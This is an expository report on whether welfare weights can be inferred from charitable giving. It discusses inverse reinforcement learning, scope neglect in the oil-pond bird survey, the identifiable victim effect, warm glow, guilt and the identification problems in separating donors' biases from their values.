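# Separating bias from values when welfare weights are inferred from charitable giving

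## What donation data show and what a learner wants from them

A welfare weight measures how much one unit of benefit to a person or group counts in a decision-maker's objective. Economists need such weights whenever a policy helps some people more than others. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) give a common way to use them, which is to multiply each person's benefit from the policy by that person's weight and average over the population. With a weight of 2 for poor households and 1 for rich ones, a policy that gives a poor household one unit of benefit ranks equally with a policy that gives a rich household two. Economists call the real or imaginary official who chooses the weights the social planner. No choice of weights is neutral, since, as Rosenfeld and Xu point out, giving everybody a weight of one is also a value judgement.

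A system built to help others, such as a program that advises a foundation or spends an aid budget, needs weights that compare children with adults, people with animals, and one patient with a thousand. Its builder could make up these weights or infer them from what people do. Charitable gifts are an obvious place to look, because donors give up their own money for someone else's benefit.

In the simplest case, a donor gives 50 dollars to a charity that buys school meals and then stops. If she was weighing the children's benefit against her own uses for the money, then at the fiftieth dollar, the number of meals a dollar buys times her weight on a meal should roughly equal what that dollar is worth to her. So if a dollar buys two meals, her weight on one meal is about half of what the dollar is worth to her. This inference assumes that she knows what a dollar buys, that she gives for the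 sake of the meals and not for the pleasure of giving, and that she did weigh the children's benefit against her own uses for the money.

### From choices to values

Computer scientists have a general version of this step called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an agent's reward function from its observed choices. The reward function expresses what the agent values in numbers. A donor's might add one point for every child treated and subtract one point for every five dollars spent. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The assumption that the behaviour is optimal has caused much of the later difficulty.

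Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list the usual reasons to infer a person's reward function rather than copy their behaviour, even though copying may seem easier: the system may have to outperform the person, work in a setting the person never faced, or be open to inspection. A system that copies a donor who has only ever answered appeals from local hospitals has little basis for deciding how to respond when a cholera outbreak starts abroad. A system with her reward function can at least work out how many people each option would treat and how much that counts to her.

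A donor turns her values into actions through a process that may be a poor one. Armstrong and Mindermann call the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, including its biases, the planner. It is unrelated to the economists' social planner, who sets weights and has essentially no biases. A donor who wants to treat as many children as possible but opens only envelopes with a photograph on them has a sensible reward function and an odd planner. A decomposition of observed behaviour is a planner and a reward function that together reproduce it.

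A learner has to assume something about the planner before it can infer a donor's values, and the usual assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational donor chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(α × EU), where EU is the option's expected utility and α sets how noisy the choice is (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*). At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows without limit, the probability that she picks the best option approaches 1. In between, she makes mistakes, and the only pattern in them is that she makes an error less often the more expected utility it loses.

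Nora, an invented donor, receives two appeals every month and sends 20 dollars to one of them. One shows a photograph of a sick child whose treatment her money would pay for. The other describes ten children with a disease that is cheaper to treat, and the same money would pay for all ten. Over a hundred months, she chooses the appeal with the photograph 73 times. Under the Boltzmann rule, the logarithm of the odds equals α times the difference in value. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so with α set to 1, the learner infers that Nora values treating the photographed child one unit more than treating the other ten together. If treated children are all she values, the photographed child must have more than ten times the weight of any child in the other appeal.

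In another decomposition, Nora gives every child the same weight, and her planner follows photographs about three times in four. This reproduces her hundred choices just as well but supports the opposite advice, since a system acting for this Nora should send the money to the ten. Armstrong and Mindermann prove how far this problem extends. Evans and colleagues illustrate the practical danger with someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats the smoking as noisy but roughly optimal choice may predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. More observations average out random noise, but if the bias is systematic, they only make the learner surer of the wrong answer.

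### The same money for any number of birds

People show scope neglect when the amount they are willing to give rises far less than in proportion to the number helped. The best-known figures on this come from a survey that asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. These figures are often quoted without their source, but the survey's details matter to anyone who wants to infer a welfare weight from them.

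They come from Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. Contingent valuation uses surveys to value things without a market price by asking people what they would pay. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, everybody involved expected a fight over whether such surveys could be used to set damages for harm to nature that people care about but never use. Exxon, which stood to gain if the method did badly, hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute, a research organisation in North Carolina, to test it. The team maintains that Exxon put no pressure on it, and William Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass what he thought was a simple test.

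The birds were migratory waterfowl, not seabirds, and they were dying in waste-oil ponds in the southwestern United States. Desvousges and colleagues recruited 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta and randomly gave each of them one of three questionnaires that differed only in the number of birds. Respondents stated how much their household would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, for a regulation that would put wire nets over the ponds, but nobody made an actual gift. The researchers then dropped about 29 percent of the answers, mostly because they contained no number or looked like a protest against the question, and in a few cases because the amounts were implausibly large. That left 281 to 288 answers for each version.

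The naive way to infer the weights is to suppose that payment equals the number of birds times a fixed weight per bird, measured in money. Dividing payment by the number of birds gives the last column.

| Birds saved each year | Mean answer | Median answer | Implied weight per bird, from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

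The weight per bird was supposed to be fixed, but it falls by a factor of about 90. With medians it falls by a factor of exactly 100, because the median answer didn't change. The weight is even less plausible when inferred from what people would add for additional birds. The average answer drops by two dollars when the number of birds rises from 2,000 to 20,000, which would give each of the extra 18,000 birds a weight slightly below zero, even though the Atlanta respondents presumably didn't want those birds to die.

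A system that took the sums at face value would value one program that saves 200,000 birds at 88 dollars per household. It would value a hundred separate programs that save 2,000 birds each at 8,000 dollars, even though the same number of birds would be saved. The system would therefore have a strong reason to split every large rescue into small ones, and would accept saving far fewer birds to do so.

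The factor of 90 is uncertain because answers varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 132 to 187 dollars. An 8-dollar difference between groups is well within chance. Desvousges and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the three distributions, and neither did Boyle, Desvousges and colleagues (1994) in the journal article that followed, *An Investigation of Part-Whole Biases in Contingent-Valuation Studies*. A modest real increase is still possible, since a rough 95 percent interval from the published spreads allows the average for 200,000 birds to exceed the average for 2,000 by up to about 37 dollars. Even then, the implied weight per bird would fall by a factor of nearly 70. Proportional answers would have put the largest group's average at 8,000 dollars, far above anything in these data.

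It is harder to know what the respondents thought they were paying for. The questionnaires also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route, as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". To someone who thinks in shares, all three are small. The article's title names a related suspected cause, *part-whole bias*, in which people value a larger or smaller good than the one in the question, perhaps waterfowl in general. According to *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, an account of the dispute over the method, researchers in the field took insensitivity to numbers seriously but attributed it to faults in the design and running of surveys, not to a basic limit of the human mind. If they are right, the division in the table uses the wrong number of birds, so the 90-fold fall is partly an artefact.

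Each respondent also saw only one number, so no one compared 2,000 birds with 200,000 and declined to pay more for the larger number. The pattern appears only when the three groups are compared, and each answer could come from someone with consistent values. A learner that treats the pooled answers as the choices of one typical donor will find an inconsistency that it can't attribute to any actual donor.

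The survey also recorded only what people said they would pay, and people tend to promise more than they give. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, cites in his foreword to the 2010 reprint a review of 28 studies in which hypothetical sums exceeded real ones by a median of 35 percent. If all three groups overstated by the same proportion, the overstatement would cancel out of the ratio, so correcting for it would not fix the naive weight. The form of payment is a bigger problem. A household that accepts higher prices under a regulation knows that every other household will pay too, while a donor has no such assurance. The survey clearly shows that the sum people offer can fail to rise with the number of birds, but it is weak evidence of how much donors care about birds.

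### One victim and many

Data on gifts to people also show the identifiable victim effect, which is easy to confuse with scope neglect. People give more to a specific, identified person than to unidentified or statistical people with the same need. The effect has two parts. With the number of victims held fixed, people give more to victims identified by details such as a name, age or photograph than to unidentified ones. They also give more to one identified victim than to a group of identified victims. Researchers disagree about how large the effect is and how often it appears at all.

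The second part goes further than scope neglect. In the bird survey, the sums stayed roughly flat as the number of birds rose. But if eight named children together receive less than one, the implied weight per child is less than an eighth as large.

To separate the effect of identifying victims from the effect of their number, an experimenter needs four appeals: one identified victim, one unidentified victim, an identified group, and an unidentified group. Real fundraising data rarely contain all four. Typically they include a letter about one named girl and a leaflet with statistics about a famine. Suppose the letter raises 12 dollars per reader and the leaflet 6 (these figures are invented). The name may have doubled gifts while the number of victims made no difference, or the name may have had no effect and donors may have halved their gifts because a famine seemed too big to fix. A mixture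 of the two would also fit the data, as would something else entirely, such as the letter being better written. A system that has to choose between helping ten unnamed patients and one unnamed patient needs to know which explanation is right, but it can't work that out from these two figures.

Statisticians call this problem "unidentifiability". A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the right kind would determine its value, and unidentifiable if different values fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word in this sense when they write of an unidentifiable reward function. Because "identifiable" can also mean that a victim's name is known, from here on this report uses "identified" and "identifiable" only for victims, and calls the statistical difficulty the identification problem. The problem is sometimes harmless. Doubling every value in a reward function doesn't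 change which option is best, so a learner doesn't need to know the scale. It is harmful in Nora's case because her two decompositions disagree about where the money should go.

### Three readings

There are three main ways to read data like these. The first is that giving reveals what donors value, so if someone pays the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, a learner should conclude that she wants something other than the largest number of living birds. The second is that giving the same amount regardless of the number helped, and giving more to a single victim, are biases that a learner should model explicitly and remove to find the underlying values. The third is that a learner should trust neither the donations themselves nor any theory of donors' errors, and should rely only on choices that stay the same when the presentation changes.

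These views differ on four questions. Can behaviour alone distinguish a bias from a value? How reliable are the donor patterns? Do donors who see the pattern in their own giving stand by it or call it a mistake? If a learner assumes the wrong model of the bias, how much does this harm the people the learner was supposed to help?

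## First view: giving reveals what donors value

A donor's giving depends on both how much she cares about the recipients and how much good she expects her money to do. Someone who infers values from gifts can try to separate these two influences. Economists have a method for doing this, although they developed it for public programs, where researchers can sometimes measure how much each recipient gained.

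### A ranking of poor households

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, infer welfare weights from the order in which a public program ranks households for help. In their model, the value of enrolling a household is

w × (b₁Δv₁ + b₂Δv₂ + … + a)

where w is the household's welfare weight. Each Δv is the program's effect on one outcome for that household, such as its consumption or its children's health, and each b is the importance of that outcome. The constant a is the value of enrolling a household regardless of any measured effect. Leaving out the constant, if two households rank equally but one gains 3 units and the other 2, the household that gains more must have only two thirds of the other's weight.

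The economists use the ranking and the estimated benefits to find the weights that make the ranking most likely. They use an ordinal logit, a statistical model for ranked data. In their version, each household's chance of taking the next place on the list follows the Boltzmann rule. The model therefore treats errors in the ranking as random, so a systematic error could end up in the weights.

Björkegren and colleagues tried the method on PROGRESA, an anti-poverty program that the Mexican government started in 1997. It paid poor households about 20 dollars a month on average and ranked them by a poverty score. The administrators chose at random which of 506 villages would start in 1998 and which would wait until 2000, so the researchers could estimate how much different kinds of household gained. They then fitted the model to the ranking of 7,767 households.

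Indigenous households ranked much higher than others. If all households had gained equally, this ranking would imply that an indigenous household had about 1.8 times the weight of an otherwise similar non-indigenous one. But indigenous households also gained much more, especially in consumption. Once the model accounts for this, their estimated weight is about 16 percent (17.4 log points) lower than that of other households, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 20 percent. An earlier version of the paper, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), estimated the benefits differently and put the gap at 11.7 percent. A program that appears to favour an ethnic group may therefore be favouring the households that benefit most.

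I would trust the direction of this correction more than the final figure.

The 16 percent depends on measuring consumption in logarithms, so that an extra peso counts for more in a household that consumes less. When the economists measured consumption in plain pesos, the weight on indigenous households was still higher than the weight on others, but by much less than the ranking alone would imply. They found the same when they used only the yes-or-no decision on who was eligible.

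They also had to assume that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not how much weight the program gives that household. They chose fine details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. Without this assumption, called an exclusion restriction, the weights alone could explain the ranking. The assumption could fail if officials cared about a kind of neediness that the data don't record and needier households also gained more. The model could then count concern for the needy as concern about the gains.

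The team suggests using the method as an audit. In 2023 it surveyed residents of Mexico, who gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) presents this as a mismatch that officials could correct. But the audit infers the weights that fit the ranking by taking the measured benefits as given. If officials had different beliefs about who would gain, their values may have been quite different from those weights.

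### What donors think their money does

Beliefs matter even more for gifts, because donors seldom have a randomized trial to go by. In the simplest model, the value a donor places on giving another dollar is the weight she puts on the recipient multiplied by the benefit she expects the dollar to bring. Her gift reveals only the product, so a donor who cares a lot about the recipient but doubts the charity's effectiveness can give the same amount as one who cares little but trusts the charity completely.

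Nora may also have chosen the photographed child 73 times in a hundred because she gives every child the same weight but doubts the other charity. Suppose that she values every treated child at 2 units. She is sure that her 20 dollars will treat the child in the photograph, but thinks there is only a one-in-twenty chance that the other charity will treat its ten children. The expected values are then 2 units and 1 unit, and the Boltzmann rule again predicts that she will choose the photographed child about 73 times in a hundred.

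A vivid appeal could work this way. A photograph and a diagnosis make it easier to believe that a child exists and that the money will reach her, whereas a paragraph about ten children may leave a donor unsure where the money goes. If so, the appeal changed Nora's belief but not her weights, and a system acting for her should combine her equal weights with the best available estimate of what each charity achieves. To find out, someone would have to ask Nora what she expects a donation to each appeal to achieve, or give her equally good evidence about both.

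Beliefs do less to explain the flat answers in the bird survey. Answers to the smallest version implied a value of 4 cents per bird. At that rate, an offer of 88 dollars would make sense if respondents expected the nets to save 2,200 birds, but the figure in their questionnaire was 200,000. Some may have doubted that figure, but it is hard to believe that they typically divided it by 90. Defending flat giving as a reasonable choice requires a different account of what donors want.

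### How a flat gift can be a preference

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, compare several models of a donor. A pure altruist cares about what the charity can do with its money, no matter who provides it. A donor moved only by warm glow takes satisfaction from the act of giving, whatever the gift achieves. An impure altruist has both motives. One utility function covers all of them:

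U = (1 − A − B) ln x + A ln G + B ln g

Here x is the money the donor keeps, G is the total the charity receives from everyone, and g is her own gift. A is the strength of her altruism, and B is the strength of her warm glow. B is zero for a pure altruist, and A is zero for a donor moved only by warm glow.

The donor with no altruism has M dollars to divide and chooses her gift g to maximise (1 − B) ln(M − g) + B ln g. Setting the derivative to zero gives g = B × M, so if she has 1,000 dollars and B is 0.05, she gives 50 dollars. The number of children helped is not in the formula, so she gives 50 dollars whether it helps one child or a thousand. Dividing her gift by the number of children would suggest that her weight per child had fallen a thousandfold, but she never placed any weight on the children's benefit. She is consistent, and more information about the charity would not change her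 gift.

A pure altruist can give a flat amount too. Suppose each dollar helps n children and she is the only donor. Her altruism term becomes A ln(n × g), which equals A ln n + A ln g. A ln n doesn't depend on her gift, so she also gives a fixed share of her money, whatever n is. She cares about the children, but each additional child counts for less, and with a logarithm this exactly cancels the attraction of helping more children per dollar. With a square root instead of a logarithm, a gift that is small relative to her income would grow roughly in proportion to n.

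So a flat gift fits either a donor who doesn't care about the children at all or one who cares a good deal but whose concern grows slowly with the number of children. Economists have found other ways to tell these donors apart.

### Tests for warm glow

One approach is to change how much other people give. Suppose the government taxes a donor one dollar and passes it to her charity. A pure altruist cuts her own gift by one dollar, which leaves both her and the charity with what they had before. Economists call this complete crowd-out. A donor moved by warm glow gets no satisfaction from paying the tax, so she cuts her gift by less.

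For example, a donor has 46 dollars, and her charity has 4 dollars from someone else. The government moves 6 dollars from her to the charity. If A is 0.5 and she has no warm glow, her gift falls by the full 6 dollars, from 21 to 15. If B is 0.5 and she has no altruism, her gift falls by 3 dollars, from 23 to 20, so crowd-out is only 50 percent.

Field studies of government spending found crowd-out far below 100 percent, and in 1989 the economist James Andreoni proposed impure altruism to explain this. Laboratory experiments have since produced estimates from zero to complete. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues point out that researchers can't infer the strength of each motive from a single measurement. When the donor has 40 dollars and others give 10, crowd-out of 80 percent fits strong altruism with a little warm glow (A = 0.40, B = 0.10). It fits equally well with weak altruism and strong warm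 glow (A = 0.09, B = 0.70), or with no altruism at all (B = 0.80). This is another identification problem, but measuring crowd-out again at a different level of giving by others helps, because impure altruism predicts that crowd-out will shrink as others give more.

To get both measurements, the experimenters paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had suffered a serious fire. The student could give money for books, which the American Red Cross would hand to the child. Nobody else was buying books for that child except a research foundation, which contributed a fixed sum for each decision. Each student made six decisions, with $40 or $46 to divide and between $4 and $34 coming from the foundation. The experimenters then carried out one of the six, chosen at random.

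The students gave 20.82 dollars on average. Crowd-out was 97 percent when the foundation gave little and 82 percent when it gave more. The paper calls this fall statistically significant, but the reported p-value is .07, so the evidence is modest. In the fitted model, the average strength of warm glow was less than a twentieth that of altruism. Nine percent of students seemed to give for warm glow alone, and the rest were split about equally between pure and impure altruists.

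These results count against the idea that people give mainly to feel good. They also weaken the warm-glow defence of flat giving, at least for donors like these. But the design favoured altruism, since each student gave anonymously and was the only person who could add to one child's books. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues don't extend the finding to all charities. They also didn't vary the number of children, so the experiment can't show how these students would have responded to ten children.

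For large charities, however, the same model predicts that gifts depend mainly on warm glow. A donor with 1,500 dollars to divide, whose warm glow is a twentieth as strong as her altruism (A = 0.4, B = 0.02), gives about 50 dollars to a charity that already has a million. At that point, warm glow contributes about a thousand times as much as altruism to her reason for giving another dollar, because her gift barely changes the charity's total. If the model is right, the records of large charities, which are the easiest to collect, reveal the least about how much donors care about recipients.

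In *Intertemporal Altruism*, Chopra, Eisenhauer and colleagues (2021) used timing to separate the motives for giving. If a donor cares about patients' recovery, she should value a donation less when it arrives later, just as she does her own money. If she enjoys the act of giving, the enjoyment comes when she decides, so the date of the transfer shouldn't matter. Participants in the experiment could direct up to 800 euros to treating tuberculosis patients and earn up to 200 euros for themselves, with delays of up to twelve months.

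When participants chose between a smaller donation soon and a larger one later, they discounted the delayed donation about as much as they discounted delayed money for themselves, as we would expect if they cared about the consequences of giving. But when their own payment and the donation were both postponed to the same later date, they became more willing to give up their own money. Ordinary discounting would reduce the value of both equally and leave the choice unchanged, so part of the value of giving apparently doesn't shrink with delay.

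Chopra and colleagues estimate that 80 percent of participants cared meaningfully about the consequences, and that just under 60 percent got meaningful satisfaction at the moment of choice. That satisfaction could be warm glow or the pleasure of seeing oneself as generous. The two motives had a correlation of −0.42 across participants, so people with more of one tended to have less of the other. A learner that infers a single set of values from everyone's pooled gifts may therefore describe few donors accurately.

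### Guilt and the act of choosing

Some gifts come from social pressure. A person may give ten dollars to a collector at her door and wish he had never called. To separate pressure from altruism, economists let people avoid the request. If someone is indifferent between facing the collector and paying two dollars to avoid him, economists usually conclude that being asked makes her two dollars worse off. Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier used similar reasoning in their 2012 work on altruism and social pressure in charitable giving.

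In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) object that avoiding a request is also a choice, and can also make people feel guilty. They borrow an example from Botond Koszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma has to divide some money with a friend. She is selfish and would love someone else to give her all of it, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she splits it equally. If she could hand the decision to someone who would certainly give her everything, she would feel responsible for that too, so she would refuse and split the money, and none of her choices would reveal what she wants.

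Suppose a person's utility U(X, x) depends on both the option x she picks and the set of options X she had. Adding any function W(X) to U changes the utility of every option within a set by the same amount, so she makes the same choices. We therefore cannot infer W from any record of her choices, even though W may determine whether she is better off when someone asks her to give.

To get around this, Bernheim and colleagues asked participants in an online experiment what feelings they expected from each way of dividing money with another person, then used people's choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered. Participants were better off with any given division when a computer picked it, without revealing the alternative, than when they picked it themselves. The difference was larger for less equal divisions, which fits the idea that people feel guilty about choosing them. So a person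 can choose the more equal division and still prefer that a computer assign her the less equal one. They also found that pricing avoidance typically understated how much people benefited from a chance to share.

Their solution requires trusting people's reports of the feelings they expect to have, which someone who relies only on choices would want to avoid. But the difficulty is serious for anyone who wants to infer welfare weights from gifts. If Norma gives entirely out of guilt, her friend's benefit has no weight in her objective, yet she gives as much as someone who counts a friend's benefit equally with their own.

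### What the donor's own money is worth to her

Even without guilt or warm glow, a gift depends on how quickly the donor's own money loses value to her. Someone who has little use for her last hundred dollars will give more than someone who needs it for rent, even if they care equally about the recipients. Gauriot, Heger and Slonim (2020), in *Altruism or Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, measured how far this can mislead researchers who infer altruism from the way people divide money. Their donor maximises

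U = (1 − A) × s^(1−r)/(1−r) + A × o^(1−q)/(1−q)

where s is the money she keeps and o is the money the other person or charity receives. A is again the strength of her altruism. The numbers r and q express curvature, which is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to her when she keeps it (r) and when she gives it (q). Researchers commonly assume that r and q are equal and then estimate A.

Gauriot and colleagues simulated the choices of 60 donors who each made 50 decisions, all with A set to 0.5. When r was 0.7 and q was 0.3, values close to those from an earlier experiment on risk, estimates based on the usual assumption overstated altruism by 47.5 percent. When r was 0.1, they understated it by 29.2 percent. The estimates were also so precise that, with q at 0.3 and r at only 0.32, the standard test rejected the true value of A in all 1,000 trials.

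The error can make groups that care equally appear to differ. Gauriot and colleagues follow other economists in modelling warm glow with strong curvature, because a first gift may bring most of the satisfaction. They model pure altruism with weak curvature, because need remains after each gift. In their simulation, both groups had an A of 0.5, but the usual method estimated 0.77 for the altruists and 0.31 for the donors moved by warm glow. In another simulation, one group had an extra 20 dollars that the researcher ignored. Its estimated altruism rose to 0.62, while the other group's stayed at the correct 0.5. A learner that treats a dollar as worth the same to every donor may rate rich donors as more caring and give extra influence to the causes they prefer.

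These simulations show how large the error can be, not how large it is in actual gifts. The error can also be corrected, at least in a laboratory. Gauriot and colleagues recovered the true values when they estimated r, q and A together. For real donors, they propose separate tasks to measure each curvature, or a simpler check based on work by the economist Christine Exley. If a donor is indifferent between one dollar for herself and two for charity, equal curvature implies that she should also be indifferent between two dollars for herself and four for charity. A charity's donation records contain no such comparisons, so a learner with only those records must assume the curvature.

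### Whether a system should copy the glow

Suppose a learner overcomes these problems and knows both A and B for a donor. It still has to decide what to do with B, which describes a benefit to the donor. There is no obvious reason to include B in the objective of a system that distributes aid on behalf of patients. The glow from giving $50 is the same whether the money treats one patient or ten. And if each gift brings its own glow, including B would give the system an incentive to split one useful grant into many small ones.

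The money belongs to the donor. If she asks a system to give on her behalf, she partly wants the satisfaction of giving, or "warm glow", and she might stop giving if the system ignored it. A reasonable compromise is to count the glow as a benefit to her, like the pleasure of a concert, and keep it out of the weights on recipients. Once she has decided to give 50 dollars, the glow is the same whether the money goes to one patient or ten, so it doesn't affect the comparison. This compromise doesn't require treating the glow as a bias, as the explicit bias models do, or disputing a donor's right to personal taste in charity.

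This compromise doesn't change how her altruism scales with the number of patients helped. If her concern grows logarithmically with that number, a system that copies it would give the same weight to raising the number treated from 10 to 100 as to raising it from 1,000 to 10,000. Anyone who thinks her gifts reveal her values has to accept this as one of them, even though the 5,000th patient benefits from treatment as much as the fifth.

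## Second view: the patterns are biases to be modelled and removed

People who hold the second view think that gifts usually misrepresent donors' values, and that a system learning from those gifts should remove the distortion. For example, a donor who gives the same amount to help ten patients as to help a thousand may still believe that every patient matters equally. If so, a system that copies her gifts will misrepresent her values by giving each of the thousand a hundredth of the weight it gives each of the ten.

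Their main argument is that a donor learns nothing about any one victim from the number of victims. A bird that drowns in an oil pond suffers no less because 199,999 others drown in the same year. If someone cares about the birds for their own sake, it is hard to see why her concern for each one should fall ninetyfold as the number rises, though psychologists have several explanations for why her feelings might weaken in this way.

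### Where the distortion might come from

Daniel Kahneman explained the flat answers in the bird survey as judgment by prototype. The question brings to mind a picture of one typical incident, perhaps an exhausted bird unable to escape, its feathers soaked in oil. The respondent reacts to the picture and turns the strength of her reaction into a dollar amount. The picture doesn't include the number of birds, so that number hardly affects her answer.

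Paul Slovic and other psychologists compare how people feel about loss of life to how they perceive things like brightness. A second candle makes a dark room much brighter, but nobody notices the hundred-and-first. Similarly, one death may seem terrible while the difference between 1,000 deaths and 1,001 doesn't register. Psychologists call this psychophysical numbing. People who experience it feel less per victim as the number grows, although they never decided that the later victims count for less.

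Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara propose another explanation, described in an article published by the British Academy, in which people judge a death toll by comparing it with the tolls they remember. Suppose someone remembers 100 disasters, of which 90 killed fewer than 10 people, 9 killed between 10 and 100, and one killed more. A disaster that kills 10 people is then worse than 90 percent of those remembered, and one that kills 100 is worse than 99 percent. Raising the toll to 1,000 can move it past only the one remaining disaster, at most. Real death tolls are similarly lopsided, with many small events and very few huge ones, so most people should become less sensitive to additional deaths as the toll grows.

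This explanation predicts differences between countries. Where mass deaths are rare, as in the UK, a medium-sized disaster should be shocking, but people should barely distinguish it from a much larger one. People should distinguish large tolls better where mass deaths are more common. Olivola and Sagara tested this with choices about risk. If 200 deaths don't feel twice as bad as 100, then an even chance of 200 deaths or none seems better than 100 certain deaths, so people will gamble with lives. They found that people gambled less in countries where mass deaths were more frequent. Changing the death tolls that people saw beforehand also changed how much they gambled.

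If different news would have changed how much a thousand deaths matter to a donor, her reaction is hard to regard as a settled value. This explanation therefore supports the second view more than the other two do. But Olivola and Sagara studied judgments about deaths, not gifts, and someone who trusts gifts as evidence of values could reply that experience shapes values too.

### A model with two biases

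The model below is an invented illustration, not one from the literature. It describes how much a donor feels is at stake in an appeal:

felt value = w × n^γ × m

Here w is the weight per person and n is the number of people the gift helps. The exponent γ expresses the compression of scope. If γ is 1, felt value doubles when n doubles. If γ is 0.5, n must quadruple for felt value to double, and if γ is 0, n makes no difference. The multiplier m applies when the appeal identifies the victim, and is 1 otherwise. For simplicity, suppose that the donor offers an amount equal to her felt value in dollars.

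To estimate γ, a researcher needs appeals that differ only in the number of people:

γ = ln(gift₂ / gift₁) / ln(n₂ / n₁)

If people give twice as much to help ten times as many patients, γ is ln 2 / ln 10, or about 0.3. To estimate m, the researcher needs appeals that help the same number of people but differ in whether they name the people helped. If an appeal for a named child raises $15 and one for an unnamed child with the same illness raises $10, m is 1.5. Once γ and m are known, the researcher can calculate w from a single gift. Debiasing then means setting γ and m to 1, which leaves a value of w × n.

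Ordinary fundraising data don't vary this conveniently. In the earlier example, the letter about a named girl raised 12 dollars per reader, and the leaflet about a famine raised 6. Suppose the leaflet describes 1,000 people. Then 12 = w × m and 6 = w × 1000^γ, so m equals 2 × 1000^γ. If γ is 0, m is 2 and the weight of an unnamed person is 6 dollars. If γ is 0.1, m is about 4 and the weight is 3 dollars. If γ is 0.5, m is 63 and the weight is 19 cents. All three combinations fit the two gifts perfectly.

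An experiment with the four kinds of appeal described earlier would provide the missing comparisons. It would also test the model's assumption that m is the same for one victim as for eight. If a name raises gifts for a single child but not for a group, m depends on n, and the formula needs another parameter.

### The missing reference point

The bird survey varied only the number of birds and identified none of them, so m is 1. Raising the number from 2,000 to 200,000 raised the average answer from 80 to 88 dollars, so γ is ln(88/80) / ln(100), or about 0.02. Even if the true difference were 37 dollars, near the upper end of the range consistent with the data, γ would be only 0.08.

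To debias the answers, a learner sets γ to 1, which makes the value proportional to the number of birds. The result still depends on which answer the learner scales from. If it scales from 80 dollars for 2,000 birds, 200,000 birds are worth 8,000 dollars. If it scales from 88 dollars for 200,000 birds, 2,000 birds are worth 88 cents. The two corrections differ by a factor of about 90, and the survey provides no basis for choosing between them.

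The formula seems to avoid this choice, but it has actually made one. When n is 1, n^γ is also 1 whatever γ is, so the formula assumes that people feel the right amount about a single bird. If we extend the fitted curve down to one bird, the amount is 68 dollars, and a household should value 200,000 birds at 13.7 million dollars a year. We can make the assumption visible by adding a reference number r, at which the donor's feelings are accurate:

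felt value = w × r × (n/r)^γ × m

If we change r and adjust w to match, the formula predicts exactly the same gifts, so more data of the same kind can't determine r.

| Number of birds at which feelings are accurate (r) | Corrected weight per bird | Corrected value of 2,000 birds | Corrected value of 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $68 | $137,000 | $13.7 million |
| 2,000 | 4 cents | $80 | $8,000 |
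| 200,000 | 0.044 cents | $0.88 | $88 |

These sums represent how much the birds should count relative to other things the household cares about. They are not predictions of what a household would pay, since few could afford 8,000 dollars a year for birds.

The reference point matters when a system compares birds with anything else, but not when it compares one bird rescue with another, because in every row 200,000 birds are worth a hundred times as much as 2,000. Suppose the same people would also give 50 dollars to treat ten children, and that γ is 0.02 for children too. If their feelings are accurate for a single individual in both cases, a child has a weight of 48 dollars and a bird 68, so a child counts for less than a bird. Any other reference number gives the same strange ratio, as long as it is the same for children and birds. But if their feelings are accurate at the numbers in the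 two questions, removing the same bias gives a child a weight of 5 dollars and a bird 4 cents, so a child counts for as much as 125 birds.

The multiplier m has the same problem. If a named patient raises 12 dollars and an unnamed patient with the same need raises 6, setting m to 1 gives everyone a weight of 6 dollars, which assumes that the name inflated the donor's concern. But if statistics numb people, as Slovic thinks, the donor may have felt too little concern for the unnamed patient, and everyone should have a weight of 12. The choice between 6 and 12 doesn't affect how a system divides a fixed budget among patients, but it matters a great deal when a system decides how much of the donor's money should go to patients at all.

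The psychological explanations don't provide a plausible reference point either. If the respondents reacted to a picture of one bird, r is 1, and the correction produces the millions in the first row of the table. If people rank a disaster among those they remember, their reaction is only a rank, and it may not be accurate for any number of victims.

### Mistakes that show up in bets

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, argue that a theory of people's mistakes will often have to include assumptions about when people don't make them, because choices in those circumstances are the most direct evidence of preferences. A reference point is an assumption of this kind. They accept that observed choices can't prove such assumptions, but point out that the same is true of the usual assumption that people never make mistakes.

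In their method, a researcher first assumes something obvious about a person's preferences, such as that she would rather have more money than less. With that assumption, the researcher can infer her beliefs from her bets and compare them with the real probabilities. If they differ, the researcher looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains her behaviour elsewhere, and uses that theory to infer her less obvious preferences.

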